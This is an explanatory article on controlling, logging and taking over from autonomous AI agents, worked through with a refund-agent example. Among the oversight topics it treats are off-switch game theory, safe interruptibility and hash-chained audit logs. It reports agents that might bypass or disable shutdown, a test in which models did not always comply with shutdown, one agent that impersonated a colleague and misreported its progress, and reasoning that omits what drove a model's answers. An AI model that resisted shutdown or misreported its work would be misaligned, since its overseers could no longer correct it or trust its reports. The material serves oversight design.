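# Control, traceability and human takeover of autonomous AI agents

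## What it means to control, trace and take over from an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several actions itself, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer. When nobody checks each step, the people responsible for an agent need a way to stop or redirect it, a record of what it did and why, and a way to take over its work.

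Suppose an online shoe shop uses an agent to handle refunds. In the first month, the agent reads each customer's email, looks up the order and drafts a refund, and a clerk checks the draft and makes the payment herself. In the second month, the agent pays refunds of up to €50 on its own and asks the clerk about anything larger. By the third month, the shop has dropped the €50 limit at night. The agent now handles about 400 requests between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., and the clerk finds a list of payments when she comes in.

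### The same model under three arrangements

The shop used the same language model throughout but changed the harness, the software that passes the model information, carries out its tool calls and keeps its records. A model on its own only produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model can express the intent to call a tool but needs a harness to execute the call. When the refund model writes a payment order, the harness determines what happens next. It can show the order to the clerk, compare the amount with €50, or send the order straight to the bank.

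Each arrangement leaves a different unattended interval, which is the work or time between two points at which a person is involved. In the first month the interval was one draft. In the second it was however many small refunds fell between two large ones, and in the third it is ten hours and 400 refunds. Autonomy is how much the agent does and decides within that interval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a property of the deployment, and the refund desk shows why. If the model misreads an order in the first month, the clerk deletes a bad draft, but if it misreads the same order in the third month, the money is gone before anyone has looked.

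*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. By that definition, a mediocre agent left running on a simple job has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult someone before every action. The model still matters somewhat, because when the agent decides when to ask, one that seldom asks will run unattended for longer even if nobody changes a setting.

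Autonomy is also separate from the range of things an agent can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes both an agent with few tools and no supervision and an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback. The night-time refund agent is like the first. It can do little besides look up orders, pay refunds and send emails, but it works for ten hours with nobody there.

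### A scale from operator to observer

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles to the car industry's levels of driving automation. For agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, which rank an agent by the role left to its user. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels by changing only that role while keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same. The same comparison can be made for the refund desk.

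| Level and role | What the refund agent does | What the clerk can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps with a refund when she calls on it, and pays nothing without her | She runs the whole process |
| 2. Collaborator | Handles some requests while she handles others, from a shared plan | She can edit its work and take over a request at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and works the queue, and asks her advice, say on worn shoes | She can pause it, comment and have steps redone, but may have no direct way to take over |
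| 4. Approver | Pays by itself, and turns to her only when it is stuck, lacks a password or reaches a payment that needs her consent | She allows or refuses, and can list beforehand which actions need her consent |
| 5. Observer | Works the whole queue and finds its own way round obstacles | She can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

The shop went from level 1 to level 4 to level 5. However, the scale ranks the user's role, which does not determine how long the agent runs unattended. If the shop had kept the €50 rule at night and held larger refunds until morning, the clerk would still have been an approver, even though the agent would have made smaller payments for ten hours while the clerk slept. The "user" can also be another AI system. An agent whose only approver is a second agent is at level 4, but a shop that wants a person involved would still consider it unattended.

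### Limiting, stopping, taking over, undoing

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, describes controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how an AI system functions. The system must be able to show the controller its state and to accept and execute the controller's instructions. For an agent that makes 40 payments an hour, the definition must also account for time. Controllability is therefore the degree to which a person can limit, stop, redirect or replace an agent in time to change the outcome.

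Wang and colleagues divide control by when a person uses it. She can limit what the agent will do beforehand, stop the agent while it is acting, or reverse the action afterwards. Taking over the task is a further ability. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from interruption, which only pauses or halts the agent. In a takeover, the user assumes control of the task environment or of steps in the work. A shop can easily have some of these abilities and lack the others.

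Suppose the payment tool rejects any refund above €200. The limit applies whatever the model writes, whereas the model might not follow an instruction to show restraint. But if the agent starts refunding €80 shoes that nobody has returned, the tool will accept every payment. Without a way to stop the agent, the limit caps the size of each mistaken refund but not how many the agent makes.

Suppose the clerk now has a stop button and presses it at midnight, when the agent has handled 80 requests and 320 remain. If only the agent's account has access to the payment system, she can stop the agent but cannot take over from it, and the remaining customers wait until somebody finds a password.

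The reverse case is worse. The clerk has her own login and begins paying from the top of the queue, but nobody has stopped the agent, which is still working through the same queue. Some customers are paid twice. ISO/IEC divides a transfer of control into two complementary parts. In engagement, the new controller takes over the control points (the switches and functions through which someone can steer the system), and in disengagement, the old controller releases them. In this case, the clerk engaged without the agent disengaging.

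A shop may be able to undo an agent's actions without being able to stop the agent, or the reverse. If the shop can cancel any payment until the bank collects the night's batch at 6 a.m., the clerk can reverse a wrong refund, but an agent that is still running may find the unpaid request in the queue and pay it again. If the shop pays by instant transfer, it has to write to customers to ask for the money back, even if its stop button works perfectly. As Wang and colleagues point out, nobody can add an undo function after the fact, because reversal depends on what the action left intact. Even a payment that the shop can cancel usually comes with a confirmation email that it cannot unsend.

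Stopping an agent does not necessarily make it safe. ISO/IEC defines a "safe state" as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. If the harness halts after sending a payment but before recording it, the request still looks unpaid, and whoever resumes the work will pay it again. The designer therefore has to choose whether a stop aborts the action in progress at once, lets the current step finish, or rolls the action back.

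### Who starts a handoff, and how the agent gets the work back

A handoff is any transfer of control between an agent and a person, in either direction. The smallest is the approval prompt, which holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. In the second month, when the agent reaches a €120 refund, it sends the clerk an approval prompt. She decides whether to allow the refund but does none of the work herself. In a takeover, she starts doing all or part of the task in the agent's place.

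Either the human or the agent can initiate a takeover. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate professional software, includes a procedure for each case. In the first, an expert watches the agent in real time and takes control if they see a critical error, a serious deviation or an action that might be irreversible. In the second, the agent uses an extra tool to request help, stating its reason and the exact assistance it needs, and the expert carries out the request. In both cases, the agent then continues from the changed state.

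The two kinds of handoff differ in who has to notice the problem. Suppose the bank's system is slow one night and returns an error message for some payments that went through. The agent treats each error as a failed payment and pays again. Based on its inputs, this is a routine retry, so it has no reason to ask anyone. A rule that requires approval above €50 does not help if the shoes cost €45. Only a person (or a separate alarm) can start this handoff. But people who watch automation instead of doing the work lose awareness and skill, and are worse at taking over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

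After a human intervenes, control often returns to the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats a run as a sequence of *T* steps and an intervention as an unbroken stretch of human steps, from *t*ₛ to *t*ₑ. It counts control as handed back if *t*ₑ < *T*, meaning the agent took at least one step after the person finished. For example, a clerk who does steps 21 to 25 of a 40-step run has handed control back, unless she continues through step 40. The paper measures the intensity of intervention as the ratio of human steps to agent steps, which is 5 to 35 if she stops after step 25.

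That measure records the return of control, but not whether the agent has what it needs to continue. If the clerk cancels nine payments by hand and restarts the agent, it may find nine requests without a payment and nothing in the queue to show that she cancelled them on purpose. One remedy is to give the agent a history of the person's actions along with the task. CowPilot, a shared web browsing system described in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), does this when the agent resumes.

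### The trace and the window to intervene

On the night when the bank is slow, the agent makes its first double payment at 2:10 a.m., and the duplicate appears at once in the bank's list. The bank collects the batch at 6 a.m. The window to intervene is the time from the first sign of a problem until nobody can prevent its effect any more. Here it lasts three hours and fifty minutes and falls entirely within the unattended interval, because the clerk arrives at 8. With instant transfers, there would have been almost no window. The shop can widen it without changing the model, for instance by having the bank collect at noon.

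Suppose instead that an alarm for duplicate payments wakes the clerk at 5 a.m. She stops the agent and has an hour left. The agent has handled 280 requests, so she has about 13 seconds for each if she checks them all. If she has no record of the night's work, she can only cancel the whole batch, which makes every customer wait because of nine duplicates, or let everything go through.

To do better, she needs the trace, which is the ordered record of one agent run. It contains the inputs, stated reasoning, actions, results and approvals. "Trajectory" and "transcript" mean much the same thing. The reasoning is "stated" because the reasons a model writes may not match the process that produced the action.

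The clerk needs the trace to find out what the agent has already done, because the agent's closing messages are a poor guide. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the refund trace shows one error and one successful payment for each affected customer, while the bank's list shows two successful payments. The clerk finds the nine duplicates by comparing the two.

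She also has to know what is pending. About 120 requests remain untouched, but the agent may have been halfway through another or about to retry a payment after an error. If she starts with the wrong request, she creates a tenth duplicate payment by hand. She also needs to know which actions she can still reverse, so that she can deal with the duplicate payments before 6 and leave the mistaken emails until she has time.

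All this assumes the trace is still available after the agent shuts down. In one design Anthropic describes, the harness writes events to a log outside itself, so after a crash a new harness can read the log and resume from the last event. A person taking over can also use such a log to resume the work from there.

Traceability is the property that lets someone follow an outcome back to the actions, information, permissions and people that produced it. This requires more than a trace of one run. The trace of that night shows the agent paying twice after an error message. Finding out who dropped the €50 rule in the third month, and who gave the agent access to the payment system, would require other records, which the shop may not have kept.

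## Why greater autonomy raises the need for control

The refund agent may misread the same share of emails on the night shift as it did in the first month, but it now issues 400 refunds before anybody checks them. Whether this calls for more control depends on what the clerk can still do when she checks, and on whether the agent has any reason to accept being stopped.

### How errors add up between checks

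Suppose an agent gets each action wrong with probability *p* and takes *n* actions between two checks. It gets all of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error before the next check is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Error probability per action | Actions between checks | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
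| 1% | 200 | 87% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18% | 0.2 |

The figures are illustrative. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake does not change the likelihood of the next.

The same formula shows how many actions an agent can take between checks at a given level of risk. A shop that accepts a 10% chance of an error between checks can leave the agent alone for 10 actions if *p* is 1%, and for 105 if *p* is 0.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how language models carry out long tasks, concludes that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the task a model can finish. At 99% accuracy, an agent has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it gets through about 693. But if *p* falls from 1% to 0.1% and the shop lets the agent run for 2,000 actions instead of 200, the chance of an error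 stays at about 86%.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption of independence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding a "useful null model" rather than a confirmed law, and concludes that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. It also describes how *p* can rise during a run. A harness that compresses a long history may drop the safety constraints given at the start, because nothing in the task refers to them until the agent violates one.

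*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of increasing length. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, it would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%. Averaged over all ten models, success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then levelled off at 52.1% on very long ones, which a constant, independent error rate would not produce either. The paper attributes the steep falls to agents' tendency to persist in a wrong tool call or guess once they have made it.

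*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague. For 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. All 81 turns followed from renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague, so they were not separate chances of a mistake.

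Such dependence makes it more useful to stop the agent after its first mistake. The agent with a 1% error rate and 200 actions a night makes two errors a night on average. If its errors come in batches of ten with a common cause, much as the nine double payments did when the bank was slow, the average can stay at two while only about 18% of nights have any errors. The shop then has fewer bad nights, but they are much worse. Stopping the agent after the first error in a batch prevents most of the batch, whereas if errors were independent, it would prevent later errors only at the usual 1% rate.

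There may also be plenty of time to stop an error before it causes a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find where the first fault entered. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A person reading the record during the run could often have seen this evidence. However, the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered. An AI model, Claude, annotated the runs, although the team compared its findings with human labels for most of them.

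### Rare, hard cases and no practice

A long interval would matter less if the person at the end of it could reliably correct what went wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument for why they often cannot. It deals with chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong, and automation makes both tasks harder.

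Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After a year of watching a screen, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced again. When he takes over, he has trouble telling whether an odd reading means the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last adjustment. He also needs more skill than usual, because something is already wrong when he takes over.

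Paying refunds takes no manual skill, but Bainbridge makes the same argument about knowledge. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and they gain this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. She reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. The clerk in the shoe shop paid refunds herself for years and knows what an ordinary one looks like. Her successor, hired after the agent took over the night shift, might first use the payment system on the night it fails.

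The operator also needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once, like the clerk woken by the alarm at 5 a.m., has no such preparation and works from minimal information.

The out-of-the-loop problem combines these two losses. Operators lose awareness within a shift, and half an hour reading a good trace may restore much of it. They lose skill over months and cannot regain it by reading, so better logs address only the loss of awareness.

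Monitoring an automatic system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers traditionally made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large to control.

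Companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If a computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, she cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable overall. In Bainbridge's words, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." For the operator to check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that she can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Otherwise she cannot trace back through its decisions to find where she disagrees.

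Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Most shops are in an easier position than a pilot because they could close the refund desk until morning. But practice becomes harder to justify as the automation improves. If an agent gets 1% of 400 nightly refunds wrong, the clerk has four mistakes a night to learn from. At 0.01%, she has one every 25 nights. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

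*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on small studies, and it does not measure how much worse people become at taking over. Measuring that requires experiments with drivers, pilots and plant operators. The argument also does not imply that designers should remove people altogether. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reading of Bainbridge, treats the variability of human behaviour as an asset that most of the usual remedies depend on.

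### Tracking, tracing and the limits of a log

Even a skilled and alert person can be in the loop only as a formality. The phrase "meaningful human control" emerged from the debate about autonomous weapons partly because of this worry, which was illustrated by an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They adapt these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility on which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own.

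A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, so that it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. The paper gives the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly every time, but it relied on the snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

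The refund agent could go wrong in the same way. The shop pays refunds because the shoes have come back, but suppose the agent pays whenever an email contains a parcel number. Its results could look perfect for months, because honest customers send both the number and the shoes, but it would also pay a customer who copied the number from an old label. The tracking condition covers what the agent would do in cases that have not come up yet, so a run of good outcomes cannot establish that the agent meets it.

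A drunk driver cannot control the car at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea of tracing to systems that many people build and run. At least one of those people must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's business, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets both requirements.

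This is a different property from traceability. Suppose the shop's records trace the nine duplicate payments back to the manager who dropped the €50 limit at night. If she did not know that the agent treats every error message as a failed payment, the trail ends at someone who did not understand what she had set running. Keeping a log would not give her that understanding, though it can show that she lacked it. The paper stresses that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the bad outcome, and is not just a way to find someone to blame.

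Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that, under both conditions, a person can be in control from a distance and ahead of time. They also accept that changing the environment can help as much as changing the system. One of their examples is a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The shop does something similar if it asks the bank to collect payments at noon.

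Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply these ideas to AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, at dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each action, she loses the time she hoped to save, but if she reviews only overall patterns, she discovers some harms after they have happened. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, let it work, and then inspect the logs and revise the rules. She has to state her aims because the agent has no reliable way to learn them from colleagues and conversation, as a human secretary would learn many of them.

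Such rules can cover only the cases their author thought of. Nobody at the shoe shop would have written a rule for a payment that succeeds but returns an error. Baum and colleagues present their approach as a complement to intervening while the agent runs, and the refund case shows why the shop needs both.

The concept has also remained relatively vague and contested in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. Two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whose reasons count. Meeting both conditions does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in full control of it. *Meaningful human control* (2021), which tries to make the theory usable for developers, describes the two conditions as high-level design requirements. They require that somebody understand the shop's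 refund agent, but do not specify how often the clerk should look at it.

### Whether an agent has reason to accept being stopped

The argument so far assumes that the agent stops when told to. Theorists have long doubted this, because being switched off would prevent an agent from achieving almost any goal. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when an agent would have reason to leave its off switch alone.

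In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. Only the human knows *U*, but the robot's goal is to get the best result for her. The robot can act at once, which bypasses her and yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can tell her what it intends to do and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off.

If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. She allows the action if it is good and presses the switch if it would do harm.

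Suppose an agent is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 on average. Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 9.5, because she allows every good action and blocks every bad one. If she instead errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 9.5(1 − *e*) − *e* = 9.5 − 10.5*e*, which exceeds 8.5 only if *e* is below about 9.5%.

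Most of the loss from a reviewer's errors comes from good actions she blocks. If she wrongly blocks a share *f* of good actions and wrongly allows a share *m* of bad ones, deferring to her is better than acting without asking only if 9.5*f* + *m* is less than 1. A reviewer who approves everything without reading has *f* = 0 and *m* = 1, so asking her doesn't change the result. If she catches every bad action but also blocks 11% of the good ones, asking her is worse than not asking.

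The better the agent, the more accurate she has to be:

| Share of actions that would do harm | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate below which deferring wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An agent therefore has less reason to defer to a badly informed supervisor, even if its only aim is to serve her. The clerk with 13 seconds per request and no trace is likely to err more often than the clerk who can see what the agent did. As agents improve, the supervisor must err less often for deferring to her to remain worthwhile in the game, but by Bainbridge's argument she also gets less practice.

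Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that human error limits their result. In their model, the human errs less often when more is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They also prove that a robot which is certain what the human wants has reason to wait only if she never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different version of the game. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot keeps its switch only if it is uncertain. But designers cannot make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

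The robot must also be uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) studies agents of this type whose programmers have made a mistake, such as reversing a sign in the agent's representation of what people value. Such an agent can ignore instructions to shut down because it misinterprets what they show about people's values. The result therefore depends on correct programming, but the off switch exists partly for cases where the programming is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that if the robot has other ways to learn what the human wants, it may do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide.

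Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The values of running the code are:

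| Human's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best policy therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though the assistant and the human are both perfectly rational and want the same thing.

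"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" proves that an agent never needs to defer to a human if it knows everything she knows, and that it can always defer if she knows everything it knows. The agent can also always defer if it can pass on all its observations, which is a theoretical argument for giving the supervisor a complete trace that she can absorb in time. In some versions of the game, however, a human who is only somewhat better informed gives the agent reason to defer less.

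The game also leaves out the value of the supervisor's time. In the example with the 5% risk, a perfect supervisor adds only 1 to the value of an action, so the agent should not ask if her time is worth more than that. There are also other possible foundations for an agent that accepts correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the choice between acting and asking without requiring the agent to be uncertain about human preferences. It also cites a proposal that ranks an agent's objectives in strict order and meets formal criteria for accepting correction without such uncertainty.

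### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

The robot in the off-switch game decides only once, but an agent that is still learning may learn from each interruption to avoid the next. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out now earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, and interruptions meant to protect it have in effect changed its task.

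One proposal is to override a robot's behaviour temporarily, for instance by making it stand still, so that the interruption does not look like part of the task. An agent is safely interruptible if repeated interruptions leave no lasting bias in what it learns. In the long run, it should choose as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate of an action's value using the best action available next, even if the agent does not take it. A forced stop therefore does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent takes next, including one a person forces on it, so it learns to rate the places where people interrupt it as less valuable. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

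Their result assumes that the agent has already been given the correct reward function. It also applies in the limit, after the agent has repeatedly tried every action in every situation, which no business would allow with real payments. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, notes that policy-gradient methods share Sarsa's weakness, though a simple modification sometimes fixes it. This is relevant to AI agents because developers often use such methods to train language models.

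Indifference to interruption also has a practical drawback, because an agent that plans as though nobody will interrupt it does not prepare for interruptions. The robot keeps going out in the rain, and somebody has to keep carrying it in. A refund agent with the same property would have no reason to record each payment promptly in case it was stopped, so the harness would have to record them.

Neither theory can predict what a particular language model will do. The newest test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), found that seven models usually complied with shutdown requests but none did so in every scenario.

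### When human intervention makes things worse

The figures from the off-switch game also support a case against human control. Suppose a clerk makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. If 5% of the agent's actions would do harm, asking her raises the average value of an action from 8.5 to about 9.0. If the shop then installs a better agent, only 1% of whose actions would do harm, asking the same clerk lowers the average value from 9.7 to about 9.4, because she now blocks far more good refunds than bad ones.

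Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. She recommends a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. Aviation applies the same principle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that pilots defer by default to the collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies, although they can override it. An agent reliable enough to leave alone will also need fewer interventions, so people will have fewer chances to make mistakes when intervening.

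This is a good argument against approval prompts for every action, but it is weaker when the possible harm is large. If the 1% of bad actions each lose 2,000 instead of 20, acting at once is worth −10.1 on average, while deferring to the same clerk is worth about 8.4. It is therefore still worth asking a fallible person about the few actions that could do serious damage, and the shop can let the agent handle the rest.

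The argument also relies on an average risk that may not hold on a given night. When the bank is slow, perhaps half of the agent's retries are double payments. Each retry is then worth −5 on average, and having the clerk review retries could raise that to about 4. But the agent assumes that each error message means a failed payment, so it still estimates the risk at 1%. At that estimate, the game implies that it should go ahead without asking a clerk who errs 5% of the time. The shop therefore needs a stop in the harness that works regardless of the agent's estimate.

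## What a record of an agent's decisions must contain, and how well records work in tests

At 5 a.m. the clerk has stopped the refund agent and is looking at its trace. She has to take over the queue, reverse the duplicate payments before the bank collects them, and later explain to the manager how they happened. She will use the trace for all three jobs, but each requires different information.

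### Taking over, undoing and explaining

To take over, the clerk needs a current list of open requests, with the last completed step for each. With only an hour left, she can use this list more easily than the full transcript. If the harness writes an entry only once a refund is complete, the list will leave out the request the agent was halfway through.

To undo the agent's actions, she needs the state before each action and a list of everything the action changed. For a duplicate payment, the list includes the payment reference, the confirmation email and anything the agent saved to its own memory. If the agent saved a note that the bank's error message means a failed payment, the note will still be there after she cancels the nine duplicates, and the agent may make the same mistake the next night.

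Deleting a step from the agent's history may not remove its influence. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which the server running the model kept cached data from steps the harness had cancelled. The leftover data changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the cancelled text was no longer in the model's input.

The explanation can wait for days, but it needs the most complete record. The manager has to see what the agent had read, which rules applied and who set them, and he has to trust that nobody has altered the record since. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026), which offers a conceptual framework but no tests, calls for systems to attribute and explain human decisions as well as the AI's. The record should therefore include the manager's decision to drop the €50 limit.

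An agent's record has to support more as the agent becomes able to do more by itself. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run computer networks and cloud services. It proposes a contract for each level of autonomy, setting out the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must gather, its duties to reverse changes and the audit requirements. The survey found comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations, where somebody might have to undo the result.

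### One log entry, field by field

Here is what a good entry for the first duplicate payment could contain:

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:10:41, by the harness's clock | Shows that the clerk can still cancel the payment before 6 a.m. |
| Agent identity | Refund agent, that night's run | Separates the agent's payments from the clerk's |
| Who delegated the task | The shop manager | Shows whose authority the agent was using |
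| Model and policy version | The exact model, and refund rules without a night limit | Shows that the €50 rule no longer applied |
| Information retrieved | The customer's email, the order and the bank's error message, each with its source | Shows what the agent had to go on |
| Tool call and arguments | Pay €45 to this customer for this order | Shows exactly what the agent asked the bank to do |
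| Result | "Payment accepted", linked to this call | Shows how the bank responded |
| Change of state | One payment to this customer in the bank's list before the call, two after it | Shows what the clerk has to reverse |
| Approval | None, because the rules did not require one | Shows that nobody reviewed the payment |

The change-of-state field reveals the duplicate, so the clerk no longer has to compare the trace with the bank's list herself.

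For a refund that needed approval, the last field should hold the clerk's name, the time, her decision and a copy of what she saw. Her screen might have shown the €120 amount and the customer's name, but not that the shop had already paid the same customer an hour earlier. A record containing only "approved" would then make her responsible for a fact that nobody showed her. Shah and Kathrotia would also count how many times the agent has used each approval, because an agent that retries or restarts can carry out one approved action twice.

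The harness has to write these entries, because a model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. The agent must not be able to change them afterwards.

### What a hash chain can and cannot expose

People can change a log too. A manager who wanted to hide his decision could edit the policy version to show a €50 limit. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

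In a chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and H is the hash function. If somebody edits entry 100 of 400, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 101. To hide the edit, they must recompute the hashes of entry 100 and the 300 entries after it. This changes the final hash, so anyone who kept a copy of the original can detect the edit. The shop could email the final hash to its accountant every morning. Agent Flight Recorder, one of the systems that Shah and Kathrotia describe, can publish such hashes on a public ledger. In tests on artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries.

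A hash chain cannot expose an event that the harness never recorded. If the agent can pay customers by a second route that the harness does not log, those payments will be missing even though the chain is intact. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was false when it was recorded. Shah and Kathrotia exclude two further cases from their design, a compromised harness and an operator who can rewrite the whole store. To guard against all of these problems, the shop needs a record that somebody else keeps, such as the bank's list of payments.

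### Actions, stated reasons and causes

The entry above records what the agent did. The trace may also include the model's stated reasoning, such as "The payment failed, so I will try again", but this reasoning may leave out something that influenced the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Researchers gave models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and they were answering questions rather than carrying out long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of a newer model, its GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

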